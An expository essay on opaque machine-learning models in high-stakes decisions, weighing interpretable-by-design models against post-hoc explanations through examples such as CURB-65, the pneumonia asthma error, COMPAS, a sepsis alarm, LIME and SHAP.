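# Black-box AI in critical sectors, and whether explainability must be a design requirement

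## What makes an AI model a black box, and which decisions count as critical

A black box is an AI model whose path from input to output people cannot follow, because the calculation is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. The input might be a chest x-ray and the output an estimate of the patient's risk of dying. Most such models come from machine learning, where developers do not write the rules of the calculation themselves. They give a program thousands of past cases with the right answers, and the program adjusts a set of numbers, called parameters, until its outputs come close to those answers. The finished model works, often very well, but its parameters have no labels to show what they mean.

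Organisations use these models where mistakes do serious harm. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives medicine, criminal justice and the power supply as examples, and links opaque models to wrongly refused parole and to dangerously polluted air being rated as safe. People disagree about whether a model must be explainable before anyone relies on it for such decisions, and about what "explainable" would have to mean.

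### Why a model can be opaque

Jenna Burrell (2016) separated three causes of opacity: deliberate secrecy, a reader's lack of expertise, and complexity. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) give much the same list in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*. The distinction matters because the causes have different remedies.

COMPAS, a risk score that US courts consult on bail and parole, is opaque because its owner treats it as a trade secret. It uses more than 130 factors, but experts designed it by hand, and Rudin concludes from its documentation that it would count as interpretable if the company published it.

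Lack of expertise is a milder problem. If a hospital printed a regression equation in a leaflet, most patients would not understand it, but a statistician could easily follow it and explain it to them without any change to the model. This is presumably why common definitions of a black box leave out lack of expertise. Rudin and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a guide to data analysis, both count only functions that are proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend.

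A model can be too complex to explain even when it is public and experts can examine it. The typical case is the deep neural network, which has many layers of simple arithmetic units, each layer working on the results of the one before. Its owner can publish every parameter and an expert can check every multiplication, but neither will be able to say why the model rated a particular x-ray as high risk. The debate over explainability is mostly about such models, although many commercial products are both complex and secret.

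A person may also fail to understand how training produced a complex model's parameters, or why a given input leads to a given output. Hatherley and colleagues call these training opacity and inference opacity. Training is hard to follow because small changes in the data, even in the order of the cases, can alter the finished model. Inference is hard to follow because the model has far more parameters than a person can hold in short-term memory.

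A model can have inference opacity without training opacity. A spam filter, for example, might store how often each of a million words appeared in past spam. Anyone could redo the counts, so it is clear where the parameters came from. But a long email draws on hundreds of them at once, too many for a reader to keep in mind. A doctor treating a single patient faces inference opacity. Training opacity matters more to an engineer who has found an unwanted behavior in a model and wants to know which data caused it.

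### A five-line score and a neural network

Pneumonia offers a good comparison, because a readable tool and an opaque one exist for the same job: estimating which patients will die within 30 days, so that doctors can decide who needs intensive treatment and who might safely go home. The readable one is the CURB-65 score. A patient gets one point for each of these:

- confusion
- urea in the blood above 7 mmol/l
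- 30 or more breaths a minute
- low blood pressure (below 90 systolic, or 60 or less diastolic)
- age 65 or over

The score comes from *Defining community acquired pneumonia severity on presentation to hospital* (2003), which pooled three studies with 1,068 patients in the UK, New Zealand and the Netherlands. The paper used regression on four-fifths of the data to find which signs were associated with death, then checked the result on the rest. The death rate was 0.7% among patients with no points, about 3% with one or two, 17% with three, 41.5% with four and 57% with five. A nurse can work out the score on paper and see what it leaves out, such as the x-ray.

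*AI predicts mortality risk in pneumonia patients* (Morton, 2023) describes the opaque tool, a deep neural network developed by Eui Jin Hwang of Seoul National University and colleagues. They developed it on chest x-rays from 7,105 patients and tested it on 848 patients from two other hospitals. Medical networks of this general kind often have millions of parameters. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect), ranged from 0.77 to 0.80. Its specificity, here the share of survivors it correctly kept out of the high-risk group, was 61% to 69%, compared with 44% to 58% for CURB-65. That is a real gain, but specificity alone can't show which tool is better because it doesn't measure how many of the deaths each tool identified.

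One patient, a 78-year-old woman, died 11 days after her diagnosis. The network had estimated her risk of dying within 30 days at 42%, while her CURB-65 score of 2 corresponded to a 3% risk in the 2003 data.

One case proves nothing about accuracy, but it shows how the tools differ. With the score, her doctor knows that one point was for her age and the other for one of the four remaining signs, and can check that sign. The network gives the doctor an estimate of 42% and a heat map, which coloured her right lung red to mark the part of the image that influenced the estimate. The map is reassuring because the lung was visibly diseased, but many people with a diseased lung survive, and the map does not explain why the estimate is 42% rather than 10%. Hwang's team conceded that the maps do not give the logic of a prediction, and that this may keep doctors from adopting the network.

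Hatherley and colleagues, borrowing from Maya Krishnan, list three worries about a doctor who cannot follow the reasoning behind an estimate. The doctor may have no justification for accepting it. They may also be unable to notice bias in it, or a spurious correlation (a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task). And when the estimate clashes with their own judgement, as 42% might well have clashed with a score of 2, they have no rational way to settle the disagreement.

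Zhu, Bak and Gao (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia* that two simple scores, CURB-65 and a related index, are still the most widely used way to predict how a pneumonia patient will fare. They also criticize such scores for missing interactions between a patient's signs and for capturing only one moment in a changing illness.

### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

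CURB-65 is an interpretable model, meaning its makers constrained its form so that people can read how it reaches each output. The right constraint depends on the field, and Rudin doubts that an all-purpose definition of interpretability is possible. For data in tables, the constraint is often to use few variables, since people can handle only about seven things at once. Elsewhere it may be only that the output must rise whenever a certain input rises, which is a much weaker guarantee. Size also matters, since people can read a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) with five branches but not one with a million. A law that required "interpretable" models would therefore need someone to define what qualifies in each field.

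The heat map over the woman's lung is a post-hoc explanation, an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces after training. A post-hoc explanation is local if it concerns one output, as the heat map does, and global if it concerns the model's overall behaviour, as a graph of average predicted risk against one input would. Many local methods, of which SHAP and LIME are the best known, are feature attributions, which give each input a share of the credit for the output. "Explainability" covers both systems with an interpretable model and those with a post-hoc explanation. Much confusion comes from using the term for only one of the two.

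Post-hoc explanations raise the question of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. An explanation can predict a model's outputs without being faithful. Suppose the Seoul network tended to give older patients higher estimates. "High risk because of her age" might then predict its outputs rather well, but it would misdescribe the calculation, because the network works from the x-ray and does not take the patient's age as an input. NIST (2021), the US standards agency, includes a requirement close to faithfulness among its four principles for explainable AI. It calls this "explanation accuracy" and asks that explanations "correctly reflect the system's process for generating the output".

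Rudin points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes the model, not the world. Anyone can see that CURB-65 adds a point for high urea, but explaining why patients with high urea die more often takes medical knowledge that the score doesn't contain.

### Which decisions count as critical

A decision is critical if an error can lead to the loss of life, liberty or security. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* contrasts these decisions with the tasks for which the field essentially developed its methods, such as reading handwriting, sorting images on the internet and placing advertisements. Showing someone the wrong advertisement does almost no harm, and the system can try again a moment later. In a critical decision, even one false alarm or missed case may be too many.

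Sending a pneumonia patient home is a critical decision in medicine. In aviation, so is a collision-avoidance system's instruction to climb or descend when two aircraft are on converging paths. In energy, Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from repair tickets, manhole inspections and cable records dating back to the 1890s. An operator who trusts such predictions will use them to choose which cables to repair. In defence, image-recognition software can mark vehicles or people in drone footage as possible targets.

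The same software can inform trivial decisions one day and critical ones the next, so it makes more sense to ask which decisions are critical than which models are. An air-quality reading, for example, usually matters little. But during the California wildfires of 2018, Google showed readings from a private company's model in place of the US Environmental Protection Agency's index, and by Rudin's account the model rated the air ideal for outdoor activities when several other models put it at dangerous levels.

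A model may take such a decision itself or advise a person who takes it. Both pneumonia tools advise. A protective relay on a power line makes the decision itself, cutting off a faulty line in a fraction of a second, too fast to wait for an operator (its logic, unlike a neural network's, is simple enough to write down). In collision avoidance, the pilot normally flies the manoeuvre, but on some airliners the autopilot can. European law draws this distinction in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to certain important decisions "based solely on automated processing". But a person with ten seconds to respond, or forty cases to clear in an hour, may approve whatever appears on the screen, in which case the model is effectively making the decision.

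### How the explanations went missing

The expert systems of the 1970s could print the rules they had used, because they consisted of if-then rules that people wrote by hand. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built to advise on antibiotics for serious infections, let a doctor ask why it had requested a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and displayed the relevant chain of rules. But writing rules by hand is slow, and for some tasks, such as recognising a tumour in an image, nobody knows how to write them all down, so developers turned to learned models. The models that became most accurate at these tasks, above all deep neural networks, had no chain of rules to print. Research on readable learned models goes back at least to the early 1990s, and the US defence research agency DARPA later set up a programme on explainable AI. Whether greater accuracy required the loss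 of readability is disputed.

### What an "explainability requirement" could demand

People use the term "explainability requirement" for at least four different demands, and the Seoul network is a convenient case to test them on.

The weakest requirement would be that whoever introduces a black box must report how well interpretable models do on the same task. Rudin proposed this as the milder of two possible mandates. Hwang's team already did roughly this by comparing the network with CURB-65, but CURB-65 is a bedside score from 2003, and a better interpretable model could be built today.

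A duty to supply some explanation, by any method, is stricter, though the heat map would probably satisfy it. Rudin reads the GDPR as imposing such a duty, and objects that it is unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

An even stronger rule would prohibit black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The network might still be allowed under such a rule, since CURB-65 had lower specificity in the Korean test. Much would depend on how thorough the search for a better interpretable model had to be, and on who had to do it. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* goes a little further. It would allow black boxes in high-stakes decisions only where "absolutely necessary", and doubts that they ever are.

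The strongest demand is to keep black boxes out of critical decisions altogether. Hatherley and colleagues note that some experts have recommended this. Under that rule, nobody could use the network on patients, no matter how many deaths it helped prevent.

Only the last two demands make explainability a design requirement in the strict sense, because they restrict which model a developer may choose. A developer can meet the others after the model is finished, by reporting on the alternatives or attaching an explanation.

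Three views underlie these demands. Rudin and others who want explanation built in hold that critical decisions call for interpretable models, because only these come with explanations that match what the model computes. Hatherley and colleagues, among others, defend explanation after training, arguing that even an approximate account of an opaque model can help people use it well. Those who put reliability first hold that rigorous testing in the conditions where people will use a model is what justifies using it, and that an explanation is welcome but cannot replace this testing.

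## The case for building explanation in from the start

Advocates of building explanation in from the start argue that people should be able to read a model that guides critical decisions, because reading it is how developers and users discover what is wrong with it. They also argue that the surrounding system should record how each decision was made, because nobody can explain a decision from information that the software discarded.

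Rudin is the best-known defender of the claim about models. She disputes the common belief that readable models predict less accurately, and argues that a post-hoc explanation is bound to be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. Much of her case is practical. People who can read a model can find faults in the data behind it and add facts that it lacks. If the model is also short, they have fewer chances to make mistakes when using it.

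### Asthma and the pneumonia models

The standard example of a fault in the data comes from a large project of the mid-1990s, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient. The project's researchers nevertheless rejected the networks as too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

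The warning came from another program in the comparison, which learned if-then rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other patients. This is medically backwards, but it was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent these patients home without the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

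If the rule program had found this pattern, the neural networks had surely found it too. The researchers knew how to deal with asthma in a network, for instance by leaving asthmatic patients out of the training data. They worried about the patterns that nobody had spotted. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive treatment, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. With logistic regression, the researchers could read every weight and easily change the one for asthma.

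Two decades later, Caruana's team went back to one of the project's datasets with a newer kind of readable model, a generalised additive model. The data covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died, with 46 facts about each. The model has this form:

log odds of death = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

The odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, and the model uses their logarithm so that it can add up its terms. Each f is a curve fitted to the data, which a doctor can view as a graph. A few terms combine two facts, such as age and cancer, and appear as coloured grids. In this model, a fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7 or more and raises a baseline patient's risk from about 10% to about 23% or more.

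On the 4,352 patients set aside for testing, the additive model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly higher than logistic regression (0.843) and two opaque methods, random forests (0.846) and boosted trees (0.849). The networks' 0.09 lead over logistic regression was on a different dataset. On this one, they led by only about 0.02, so the additive model roughly matched them.

This model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but a graph now showed the mistake. A doctor could delete the asthma term or redraw its graph to raise the risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the remaining predictions. Removing asthma from the data and retraining might not fix the mistake, because the new model could learn much the same pattern from related facts, such as chronic lung disease.

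In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably because those patients received earlier or more intensive care. The graph for heart rate had a strange shape, and the team found that the dataset contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled it had apparently treated these as normal and entered them as zero. A hospital that entered a patient's true heart rate of 75 would have been using the model in a range where it had no data.

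Ordinary testing would not have caught the asthma error. The test patients had received the same intensive care as the training patients, so rating asthmatics as low risk improved the model's score. Caruana (2022) remarks that such a model would suit a health insurer, who wants to predict what will happen under the usual care, but that it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. This is the strongest part of the case for readable models, because the error is dangerous and yet raises the accuracy score.

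Readable models also have limits. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract, reports that the readable rule program of the 1990s produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so those patterns went unnoticed until the additive model displayed them. The reader must also know enough to recognize an error. Any doctor would object to the asthma graph, but the age graph has small jumps in risk at 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether these came from retirement, from the way doctors treat very old patients, or from chance. The data also do not show how high the corrected asthma term should be, since few asthmatic patients went without treatment.

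Size is another problem. A determined doctor could read all 56 terms of the pneumonia model in an afternoon. The same team built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, but it has more than 4,000 terms, and nobody would read them all. The team instead listed the terms that mattered most for a single patient. This helps the doctor treating that patient but is a poor way to find errors that affect other patients.

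A post-hoc explanation might also have exposed the asthma pattern. Rudin says that either an interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation would have revealed a similar fault in a network that read chest x-rays. Her preference for interpretable models must therefore rest on cases where the explanation shows no fault. If the graphs are the model and they show no such pattern, the model doesn't contain one, whereas a post-hoc explanation may show no pattern only because the method missed it.

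### Correcting the data in New York

In Rudin's project on New York City's electrical grid, reading the model helped the team improve the data. The repair tickets were free text, and the records were hard to combine into one database. When the team ran different algorithms on a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Larger gains came from reading the results, working out why some looked odd, correcting the data and training again. In the process, the team found errors in the records and false assumptions about how the data had been generated.

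Suppose a model rated recently inspected manholes as the most likely to fail. An engineer who could see this pattern might guess that inspectors had visited the trouble spots first, and would then stop treating inspection as a cause of failure. Someone who saw only a list of risky manholes would have no reason to ask about inspections.

The project's most accurate models were short and used variables with a clear meaning. Researchers usually test algorithms by comparing them on a fixed dataset, and Rudin concludes that this misses the main benefit of a readable model. Her account is first-hand, but it comes from unusually messy data. A team that starts with clean and complete records has less to gain from reading its results, and she accepts that a black box is much easier to build then.

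### What COMPAS leaves out, and what people type in

COMPAS, a secret risk score that US courts use, illustrates her other two points. In the 2016 Loomis case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider it at sentencing. The score estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, but according to Rudin it ignores how serious the current offence is. Judges are supposed to weigh that themselves, and she suspects that many do not know this.

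A judge may see a low risk score for a defendant accused of an unusually brutal assault. She has reason to raise her estimate of the risk if the score leaves out the brutality, but if the score already includes it, she would be counting it twice. She could check this against a published list of the score's inputs. To decide how much to adjust her estimate, she would also need to know how much weight the score gives to other facts, such as earlier convictions for violence.

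People type in the answers for COMPAS's 130-odd factors by hand. If they get 1% of the entries wrong, and errors occur independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). Rudin's estimate is more cautious, at more than half. She reports that typing errors in COMPAS seem to be common and have sometimes decided whether a defendant got bail, so two people with identical histories can receive different decisions.

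She assumes the 1% error rate for illustration, and most single errors among 130 entries probably change the score very little. At the same rate, only about 5% of forms for CURB-65, a bedside pneumonia score with five entries, would contain an error. But each error would matter more, because one wrong point can turn a score of 3 into a 4, and the death rates for those scores were 17% and 41.5%. The calculation also supports short models rather than readable ones. If the owner of COMPAS published it, people could read the model, but clerks would still have to fill in 130 entries. Publication would make those entries easier to check, though, because a defendant could work through the form and find the mistake.

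### Who must show that a black box is necessary

Rudin does not expect companies to give up black boxes voluntarily. A company that sells predictions one at a time might lose its whole business if customers could copy the formula from a short table. She also writes that a prisoner may serve extra years because of an error in a complicated score, while the company that made the score is unaffected. She compares such companies to the credit-rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis.

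She therefore proposes two possible laws for certain high-stakes decisions. The first would ban black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The second, which is milder, would require reporting how well interpretable models perform.

The ban would shift the burden of proof from critics to sellers. At present, a critic who objects to a court's risk score has to show that it does harm, which is difficult when the score is secret. Under the ban, the seller would be responsible for making sure that no equally good readable model existed before offering a black box. Rudin suggests that selling a black box when such a model exists could count as false advertising. Since nobody can prove that a readable model is impossible, the seller would be taking a risk. The seller would have to withdraw the black box if, for example, a university group published an equally accurate readable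 score the following year.

The duty to report would leave the choice with the buyer, who could see how much accuracy the black box added and decide whether that was worth the loss of readability. It would also force developers to try readable methods, but they would have little reason to make those methods work well. Rudin complains elsewhere in the paper that people might compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 and conclude that readable models are inaccurate, and a developer could comply with the law by making that same comparison.

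Both proposals depend on what counts as equal performance, and the pneumonia project shows why that is a problem. On the dataset where the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, no readable model in the comparison came close to the networks. The ban would have let the hospital use the networks despite their asthma error, because the error improved their test scores. The researchers who refused to use them applied a stricter standard than Rudin's law would have. A regulator could avoid this by asking experts to judge performance on the decision itself, such as whom to send home, but that is much harder to write into a statute than an accuracy score.

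Rudin admits that if lawmakers applied her proposed ban too broadly, it could discourage companies from work that would benefit the public. She expects it to remove secret reoffending scores and perhaps some credit scores, where she believes good readable alternatives exist.

### Explainability as a software requirement

A hospital or court uses a model as part of a larger software system that collects the inputs, fills in missing values, compares the output with a threshold and shows the result to someone. A mistake at any of these steps can cause a bad decision even if the model is faultless.

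Engineers call the qualities a program must have, such as speed or security, non-functional requirements, to distinguish them from what the program must do, such as sounding an alarm. Köhl, Baum and colleagues proposed adding explainability to these requirements in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (2019), and Chazette and Schneider developed the idea in *Explainability as a non-functional requirement* (2020). A team that treats explainability as a requirement has to specify it before writing the program, set aside money for it and test it before release. The team also has to weigh explainability against other requirements. *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022), a survey, notes possible conflicts with security, cost and precision, and reports that Köhl and colleagues suggested mapping the requirements in a diagram to limit these conflicts.

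Explainability in this sense means more than making a model readable. Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024) argue that users need kinds of explanation that interpretability does not usually provide. For example, a nurse may understand a risk score and still not know why the program has stopped updating it.

The most detailed method comes from Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*. They took the name from "privacy by design", the principle that engineers should protect personal data from the start of a project. A domain expert, often a lawyer, first lists every explanation the system must be able to give. For each one, the expert states who will receive it and what it must contain, and writes an example sentence. Engineers then use these sentences to identify the data each explanation needs, and make the program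 record those data whenever it makes a decision. Finally, people with a stake in the system check whether sample explanations serve their purpose.

The records have to show where each piece of data came from, what the program did with it and when, and which person or piece of software was responsible. Huynh and colleagues want these records kept for every decision, so that nobody has to reconstruct a decision after a complaint. In two trial applications, one for credit cards and one for school places, the team had to revise its work 13 times, in some cases because the program had never recorded a fact that an explanation needed. The team found these gaps during development. If it had found them only after a real applicant complained, the missing facts might have been impossible to recover.

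None of this requires anyone to examine the model's inner workings. In one of the team's sample sentences, a bank tells a credit-card applicant that it used an automated system, which considered the application form and a score from a credit agency. This is true, and it helps someone who suspects that the agency has the wrong records, but it doesn't explain how the agency calculated the score. A company could fully meet such a requirement while using a model that Rudin would ban.

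### A sepsis alarm, worked through

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works better the sooner it starts. A hospital might want software that checks each patient's readings every few minutes and alerts a nurse when the risk of sepsis passes a threshold. Before choosing a model, the team would ask who will need an explanation.

| Who asks | What they need to know | What the system must record |
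|---|---|---|
| Nurse at the bedside | Which readings set off the alarm, and whether they are right | Each reading, with its time and source |
| Doctor deciding on antibiotics | What the score leaves out | The full list of inputs, and any missing or estimated values |
| Patient or family | Whether the alarm affected the treatment | When it sounded, who saw it and what they did |
| Investigator after a death | Whether the alarm behaved correctly on what the hospital knew at the time | The model version, the threshold and the data as they stood at that minute |

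For the nurse, the requirement might include a sample sentence such as "Alarm at 03:10: breathing rate 28 at 03:05, temperature 38.9°C at 02:50, no lactate result yet." (Lactate is a substance in the blood that often rises in sepsis.) The sentence is short because she has other patients. Chazette and Schneider call explainability a double-edged sword because explanations can also make a system harder to use, as a page of graphs would for a nurse on a night shift.

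The team then needs a way to tell whether the explanation works. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) points out that explainability requirements often go wrong here, because they describe communication with users but still have to be verifiable. A requirement to "explain alarms clearly" can't be verified, because no program could ever fail it. The hospital could instead show 20 nurses a set of recorded cases, some with a mistyped temperature, and require that at least 18 nurses pick out the reading that needs checking within 30 seconds. Engineers would separately test faithfulness by changing the breathing rate to normal and running the model again. If the score barely moves, the breathing rate was not an important cause of the alarm, even if the screen listed it as one. An additive model with separate terms passes this test automatically, because the sentence on the screen reports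 the terms that the model added up.

Published tests are often less demanding. In *Requirements on Explanations*, Chazette, Klös and colleagues added explanations to a commercial navigation system and found in an experiment that people used it more often and were more satisfied with it. That is a good result for a navigation company, but a hospital would want to know whether the nurses made better decisions, because a nurse may be satisfied only because she trusts the alarm too much.

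Some of the information in the table disappears quickly. Suppose a laboratory receives blood taken at 02:00 and returns the result at 04:00, but the patient's chart lists it under 02:00. An investigator who reconstructs the case from the chart a month later will wrongly think that the alarm had this result at 03:10. If a nurse corrected a mistyped reading at 03:30, the chart may show only the corrected value. The supplier may have replaced the model without keeping the old version, and the nurse who dismissed the alarm will probably not remember why. The hospital can keep all of this information cheaply if it plans to do so beforehand, but no later method of explanation can recover it.

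With complete records, an engineer can run even a black box again on the same data and check that it gives the same score, but the records don't show the reasoning behind that score. Suppose the model has learned that patients are likely to have sepsis if a doctor orders a lactate test. This is true, since doctors order the test when they suspect sepsis, but an alarm that relies on it will tend to sound when the doctor is already worried and stay quiet when nobody is. As in the asthma problem, the behaviour of the staff is hidden in the data. In an additive model, the lactate order would have its own graph, and someone could remove it before the alarm went into use.

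### A call for medical models that are readable by design

Bektaş and Gönen (2025) of the Sloan Kettering Institute, in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, extend the demand to medicine as a whole. They want developers to treat interpretability as a basic design criterion, "not as an afterthought", but they do not think it is sufficient. A model should also pass tests at other hospitals and come with measures of uncertainty for its estimates. They give the example of a sepsis model that works at one institution but may fail at another with different patients.

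They concede that simple bedside scores may be too inaccurate for complicated data such as genetic measurements, and propose more flexible designs. One design compares a new patient with a few typical earlier patients. A doctor might learn that the new patient's risk is intermediate because the case resembles one person who died early and another who lived longer. Another design groups genes by biological function and learns how much weight to give each group. In a study that predicted tumour volume, a model of this kind was at least as accurate as methods such as random forests and used far fewer measurements.

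These designs are interpretable only in a loose sense. Knowing that a model relied mostly on one group of genes helps a biologist looking for the cause of a disease, but it does not show how the model turned those genes into an estimate. The heat map over a diseased lung has the same limitation, although the weights, unlike the heat map, are part of the calculation. Rudin allows for such cases by treating interpretability as a matter of degree.

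### Do readable models cost too much?

The obvious objection is that all this takes time and money. Rudin agrees that a readable model is usually harder to build. Someone who knows the field has to decide what "readable" should mean there, and the computer then has to find an accurate model within those limits. For a points score like CURB-65, her method looks for the set of points that gives the smallest value of

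prediction error + λ × number of facts used

where λ is the price of each additional fact. If error means the share of cases that the model gets wrong and λ is 0.01, the program adds a fact only when doing so removes at least one error in every hundred cases. The difficulty is that points must be whole numbers. If each of ten facts can receive anything from −10 to 10 points, there are about 17 trillion possible scores.

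People struggle to do this by hand. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding and dropping variables in search of a good score. Newer algorithms can find the best score, or nearly the best, in a few minutes if the number of variables is moderate. But expertise is still scarce. Rudin says many organisations have no analysts who can build such models, partly because universities now train researchers in neural networks instead.

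Huynh and colleagues measured how long it took to build the records and explanations around a model. The school-places application needed 12 sentences and took 3.2 working days, or about two hours a sentence. The credit-card application took about six and a half hours a sentence, but that included part of the work on software that the team later reused. A hospital would need more time, because the engineers had designed the method themselves, worked with simulated decisions, and did not count the time needed to list the explanations or connect everything to a working system. But even ten times as much work would be a small expense for a hospital that is buying an alarm for all its wards.

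Rudin's main reply is that in high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. This is persuasive if one considers everyone affected, but the developer pays the analyst, while the flaw harms the patient or prisoner. A company that considers only its own finances will therefore keep choosing the black box. For this reason, Rudin wants a law and suggests paying developers a lump sum to build a readable model and release it to the public. The payment would replace the licence fees that secrecy now protects, and she expects universities and charities to be interested even if companies are not.

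## The case for explaining an opaque model after it is trained

People who defend explanation after training usually start from accuracy. If an opaque model predicts deaths from pneumonia better than any readable one, a hospital that gives it up may lose patients it could have saved. These defenders would rather keep the model and use a separate method to explain its outputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observe that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A deep network is too hard to follow to serve as its own explanation, so it needs a simpler "explanation model", which they define as any interpretable approximation of the original.

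The approach is also convenient because a hospital can add an explanation to a model it already uses. Some methods work even on a model whose workings are secret, because they only require running it many times and recording the outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that such a method lets people compare very different models on the same terms and will also work on types of model not yet invented.

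### The DARPA programme

DARPA was the main early sponsor of this research, and its four-year programme on explainable AI began in May 2017. According to Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, the agency intended the programme for intelligence analysts, who were receiving recommendations from software that often raised false alarms, and military operators, who would have to decide which missions to give to autonomous vehicles. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and another studied the psychology of explanation.

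DARPA funded interpretable models and neural networks designed to learn features that people could recognise, as well as post-hoc explanation. But its planners believed that the most accurate methods tended to be the hardest to explain. They illustrated this trade-off with a chart they called "notional", so the chart is not evidence that the trade-off exists.

The programme judged explanations by their effect on people. Teams compared users who received full, partial or no explanations, and measured how satisfied they were, how well they understood the system and how well they did their task. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, by Matt Turek, who led the programme, reports 12,700 participants, of whom about 10,800 worked through the studies unsupervised, for instance on a crowdsourcing website.

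The results were mixed. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the system was wrong, which is the most encouraging result for critical decisions because that is when someone needs to overrule it. Users' preference for explanations is weaker evidence, because people may like an explanation that doesn't improve their judgement. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), one of the teams, concluded that explanations must be closely tailored to the situation.

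### LIME: a simple model around one case

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, explains one output at a time. It relies on the fact that a model may be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply near a particular case, much as a winding road is nearly straight over a few metres. The software works as follows:

1. It divides the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a medical note or patches of an x-ray.
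2. It makes many altered copies, each with some parts deleted at random.
3. It runs the black box on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives more weight to copies that closely resemble the original.
5. It fits a simple model to these outputs, usually a sum with one weight for each of a few parts.

In the last step, the software looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ closeness(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

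where f is the black box and z is an altered copy. The weights in g are the explanation. For a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model that sorted internet posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The model was right on 94% of the test posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and happened to appear almost entirely in the atheism group. On web pages from other sources, the model's accuracy fell to 57%. A second version, trained without many of these words, did worse on the original test (89%) but better on the new pages (69%). Most of the non-experts who saw explanations of both models picked the second, even though the first had the higher test score.

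Like the asthma error in the pneumonia models, this fault raised the test score, but here a post-hoc explanation exposed it. The fault was easy to recognise, as was one in another of the team's tests, where a model told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted that model before they saw the explanations and only 3 did afterwards. People can easily see that snow is not part of a wolf, but a doctor may not know whether a highlighted patch of lung should matter.

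Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME can't explain everything. If a model labels brown-tinted photographs as "retro", no list of patches will show why, because the tint is everywhere. And if the model's behaviour is complicated even for inputs close to the one being explained, no simple sum will fit it. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits the altered copies and showing the result to users, to give them some warning of a bad explanation.

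### SHAP: sharing out the credit

Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of dying at 10% with neither of two risk factors, 30% with factor A alone, 20% with factor B alone and 80% with both. For a patient with both, how much of the 70-point rise is due to A depends on the order in which the factors are added. A adds 20 points if it is added before B and 60 if it is added after.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, averages a factor's contribution over every order in which one could add the factors. The formula comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide the winnings of a group among its members:

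φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of factors, S is any set of factors that leaves out i, |S| is the size of that set, and f is the model's output when it has only those factors. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two factors there are two orders, so each counts for half:

φ(A) = ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (80 − 20) = 40

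φ(B) = ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (80 − 30) = 30

The credits and the starting risk add up to the model's output (10 + 40 + 30 = 80). Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values have this property and two others. The other two are that a missing factor receives no credit, and that a factor's credit never falls when the model changes so that the factor matters at least as much in every combination.

LIME gives no such guarantee. If the copies in this example lose half their weight for each factor removed, LIME assigns about 47 points to A and about 37 to B. Its simple model then estimates the patient's risk at 76% instead of 80%, and gives someone with neither factor an impossible risk of −8%. Lundberg and Lee worked out different weights that make the same fitting procedure produce the Shapley values.

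| Change in risk, in percentage points | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the factor to a patient with neither | 20 | 10 |
| Removing it from a patient with both | 60 | 50 |
| SHAP credit | 40 | 30 |
| LIME credit, with the weights above | 47 | 37 |

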